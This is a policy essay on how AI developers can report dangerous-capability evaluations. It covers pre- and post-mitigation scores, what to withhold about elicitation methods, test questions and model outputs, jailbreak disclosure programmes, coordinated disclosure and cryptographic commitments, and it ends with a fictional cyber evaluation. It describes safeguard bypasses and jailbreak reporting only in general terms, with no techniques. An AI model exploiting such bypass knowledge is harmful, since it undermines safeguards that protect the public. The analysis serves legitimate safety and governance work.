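A developer can test a model with its safeguards off, which shows what it can do, or with them on, which shows what an ordinary user can get from it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue that companies should always report both results.

They illustrate the point with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They then used an AI model to turn those questions into dangerous-sounding requests, kept 39 that a filter flagged as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

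| Model | Chemistry score | Dangerous requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The two OpenAI models showed about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o was much more likely to use it. Readers need the second column to tell these two models apart and the first to tell o1 from Gemini. The figures are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six, and Bowen and colleagues say they are not a proper safety assessment.

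A government can use the result without safeguards to judge how bad a theft of the model would be, and the result with safeguards to judge whether selling access is reasonable. An attacker can learn from the gap between the two results how much a bypass would help, but anyone trying to bypass a safeguard already assumes it blocks something useful.

Bowen and colleagues would require less public disclosure than this argument suggests. At minimum, developers would state whether the model crossed each threshold, without giving precise scores. Where details are sensitive, government AI institutes would get the full methods and results and write a public summary for the system card. The institutes would also get the model without its safeguards so they could run their own tests. FAR.AI's web summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, goes further and suggests that companies consider publishing raw scores.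 That is the better policy because a threshold result alone doesn't show how far the model was from the threshold.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't do anything dangerous, it may not matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusals still show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. A more practical objection is that a version without safeguards is worth stealing, so creating one just for a report adds risk. They would handle this with strict security and limited access, which is reasonable if the company tests such a version anyway.

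### Methods, questions and answers

Other evaluators need to know how a company ran its test. STREAM asks companies to report how many questions the test had, what form the answers took, who wrote the marking scheme, and whether the markers agreed. Publishing these details gives an attacker almost no help.

It is harder to decide what to withhold about elicitation. STREAM requires at least a list of methods, covering how testers prompted the model, what tools it had, and how it chose among several answers. Full marks require much more detail, including time limits and, if possible, example prompts. If a sensitive detail is the only way to show that the testing was thorough, the company can omit that detail and have an outsider confirm in the report that the testing was thorough.

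The exception should be narrow. A company that ran the model ten times and gave it a search engine can say so. A company should keep a method secret if it makes a public model much better at a harmful task, but should still publish how much difference the method made. Boyd would probably withhold even that figure, because attackers would learn from it that a better method exists. But defenders would also learn that the ordinary score understates the danger, which seems more important.

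Test questions can be hazardous if they show which obstacles an expert considers important. Harmless questions may also need protection, so that developers can't train models on them. STREAM asks for one example question and answer, with major parts redacted if necessary. Its own example lets readers see what kind of test was used without learning the answer. It blacks out the organism and more than a thousand words of procedure, but keeps the form of the question and gives its difficulty as the 54th percentile.

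Developers have the strongest case for withholding the model's successful answers, because an attacker could use them without the model. Few defenders need them. A specialist has to confirm that an answer would work, and a health agency may need to know what kind of threat to prepare for, but both can usually read the material on the developer's premises, which avoids making extra copies that could be stolen.

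Donohue would object that permanent secrecy lets officials ignore a danger. Her objection is fair for software, because an attack becomes harmless once the flaw is repaired. But a working biological protocol may stay dangerous for decades, and developers can tell the public that a model produced one without publishing the protocol itself.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI companies, divides information from biological safety evaluations into three tiers according to who should see it. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns about attention hazards, meaning that a report may give people the idea of using AI for harm even if it contains no instructions. This is a good reason to describe a biological result in general terms.

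### Flaws and bypasses

When a model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the owner needs all the details, but the public needs very few until there is a patch. This is common to all three positions, which differ about what to do when the owner is slow to release one. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, so the patched share should rise, but plenty of owners will probably miss a 90-day deadline.

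The disclosure deadline should usually stand, because publicity makes software companies patch faster. An extension makes sense if the flaw is in equipment that takes years to replace, or if the volunteers who maintain the software have received more reports than they can handle. The AI developer should ask an outside reviewer to approve any extension, because it might otherwise grant one as a favour to a large customer or business partner.

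Weaknesses in a model's safeguards are different because the developer owns the flawed system and would be embarrassed by publicity. Developers should publish how long testers took to bypass the safeguards and whether the weakness still exists, but keep the technique secret until they fix the weakness. They should also privately tell other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. Once several developers have fixed it, they can publish a general description, as Idaho National Laboratory did with common flaws in control systems.

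Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear risks is closed, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The company's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks accepts reports from anyone, requires no nondisclosure agreement, and lets people publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk.

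That may be right, but the contrast is still defensible because owners can patch software, while nobody can recall biological instructions. Keeping a technique secret doesn't justify hiding that testers found one.

### Who hears first

A company that has decided to warn defenders privately still has to find them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system based on how the software industry reports flaws. Its designers interviewed 66 experts.

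Whoever discovers a dangerous capability, whether an employee, a contractor or an independent researcher, reports it to a government coordinator. The coordinator identifies the type of threat and passes the report to a lead agency, such as the federal cybersecurity agency CISA for hacking or the health department for biology. That agency brings in others who can act, including companies. The aim is to give them "maximal time to respond" before the public finds out.

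A report would name the model and give the results of all its dangerous-capability tests, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which defenders rarely need but thieves would want. The coordinator would protect trade secrets from public-records requests.

The paper estimates that an office of 15 people with $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. At 7 to 67 reports per person, staff could read them, unlike most of the protected documents that FERC receives. The paper suggests several possible homes for the office. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a shorter version from the think tank IAPS, picks the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

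In a hypothetical case in the 2024 paper, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become very good at attacking critical infrastructure. CISA confirms this, and federal agencies use the model to find weaknesses and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

This is a good account of what the warning is for, but it is optimistic about how quickly defenders can make repairs. Utilities can't rebuild substations in a year, and Anthropic's figures suggest that even software owners may struggle. "Maximal time" also sets no deadline, so an office that always gave defenders more time could end up with the same permanent secrecy as the CEII rules.

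A coordinator would be most useful in biology. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, cybersecurity has fairly well-developed arrangements for sharing information, but government and industry have no established way to share it about biological risks. Without a coordinator, a developer with a worrying biological result has to guess which official to contact.

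### Making secrecy accountable

Four tools help outsiders tell justified secrecy from a cover-up.

Developers should set a date, or an event such as a patch, after which they will publish each withheld item unless a reviewer accepts a new reason for secrecy. The wait should be much shorter than the five years allowed for CEII, because rivals catch up quickly.

A redaction note should state what kind of material is missing, roughly how much, why, and until when. "Four pages describing an attack on unpatched software, withheld until the patch or 1 June" is much more informative than a gap. The note should also list every test the company ran, including those missing from the summary.

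An outside reviewer then reads everything and signs a public statement. STREAM lets a company omit hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body says something relevant about them in the report. Bowen and colleagues would have the institute write the summary, giving the company less control over the wording. Either way, the reviewer should say whether any withheld result contradicts the published conclusion, which matters more than whether each redaction was technically justified.

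The fourth tool is a cryptographic commitment, the method behind the fingerprints that Anthropic published for unpatched flaws. *Trust but Verify* (2021) compares it to handing over a locked box and keeping the key. The developer computes

$$c = H(m, r)$$

where *m* is the report, *r* is a long random number and *H* is a standard function that turns any text into a short code. The developer publishes only *c* at first, then reveals *m* and *r* when the secrecy ends.

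According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a cryptographic commitment to a report must be hiding, so that the code *c* reveals nothing about the report, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly find a different report with the same code. A company can be committed to a particular model in the same way, which stops it from passing an audit with one model and selling another.

The random number matters when the secret has few possible values. If a developer publishes the code for "score: 26 out of 40" without one, an outsider can compute the codes for all 41 possible scores and see which one matches. Adding a 256-bit random number makes that search infeasible. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) adds randomness for this reason when it commits to household account balances, which also fall within a limited range.

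The mathematics behind a commitment can't stop a company from committing to ten different forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November, reduces this problem by keeping withdrawn entries visible and marked. The ledger's dates also need care, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day the code first appeared. The code proves only that the text existed by the time an outsider saw the code.

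A developer can also refuse to reveal the text, or commit to a report that was false from the start. The first problem is easy to solve by giving the reviewer a copy of the report and the random number on the day of the commitment. Solving the second requires a reviewer who can see the original test records.

### An invented cyber evaluation

A fictional developer, Halden, is about to test an unreleased model called Tern on 40 hacking tasks in a simulated network. Before the test, Halden publishes its danger threshold. Tern crosses it if, with its safeguards off, it solves more than 20 of the 40 tasks within ten attempts each.

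Tern solves 26. It also finds three unknown flaws in real products that the simulated network happens to use.

| Part of the report | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The rule, and the fact that Tern crossed it | The same |
| Score | 26 of 40 tasks | The result of every attempt |
| Human baseline | Twelve professionals averaged 18, with eight hours per task | Anonymous individual results |
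| With safeguards on | 2 of 40 tasks | Which two, and why the safeguards failed |
| Elicitation | Ten attempts and standard tools; one withheld method raised the score from 17 to 26 | The method |
| Questions | One example, without product names or steps | All 40 |
| Outputs | A reviewer confirmed that the attacks worked | The attacks |
| Flaws | Three, one of them severe | A separate report for each owner |
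| Safeguard weakness | Testers got through in 30 hours; Halden has fixed the cause | The technique |

The public column lets readers challenge Halden's assessment. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of such problems, Tern's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so the model may have only just crossed the threshold. Readers can also see that Tern would have scored 17, below the threshold, without the secret method. A company that left out the row on that method could have used the lower score to call Tern safe.

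Only the reviewer, a government institute, sees everything in the restricted column. Each product's owner gets only the report on its own flaw, and other evaluators get the questions and the method under an agreement. A thief who broke into one owner's computers would therefore learn about one flaw, instead of getting all three and a set of working attacks.

Halden tells the institute and the three owners the day after the test. It posts its commitments on day 3 and releases Tern with the public report on day 60. Two owners have issued patches by then, and Halden publishes the flaws they fixed on day 90, after customers have had time to install the patches. The third flaw is in industrial equipment that will take two years to replace. The institute agrees to an extension and reviews it every six months, while the manufacturer tells its customers how to limit the danger.

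Halden makes a separate commitment for each part of the report, so that it can later reveal one part without publishing the attacks. A year after the release, a journalist claims that Halden knew about the safeguard weakness before it sold the model. The institute reveals the section on safeguards and its random number, and anyone can check that they match the code from day 3. The section includes the weakness, with a note that Halden planned to fix it before release. If the weakness had been missing, that would not have cleared Halden, because staff could have known about it without reporting it.
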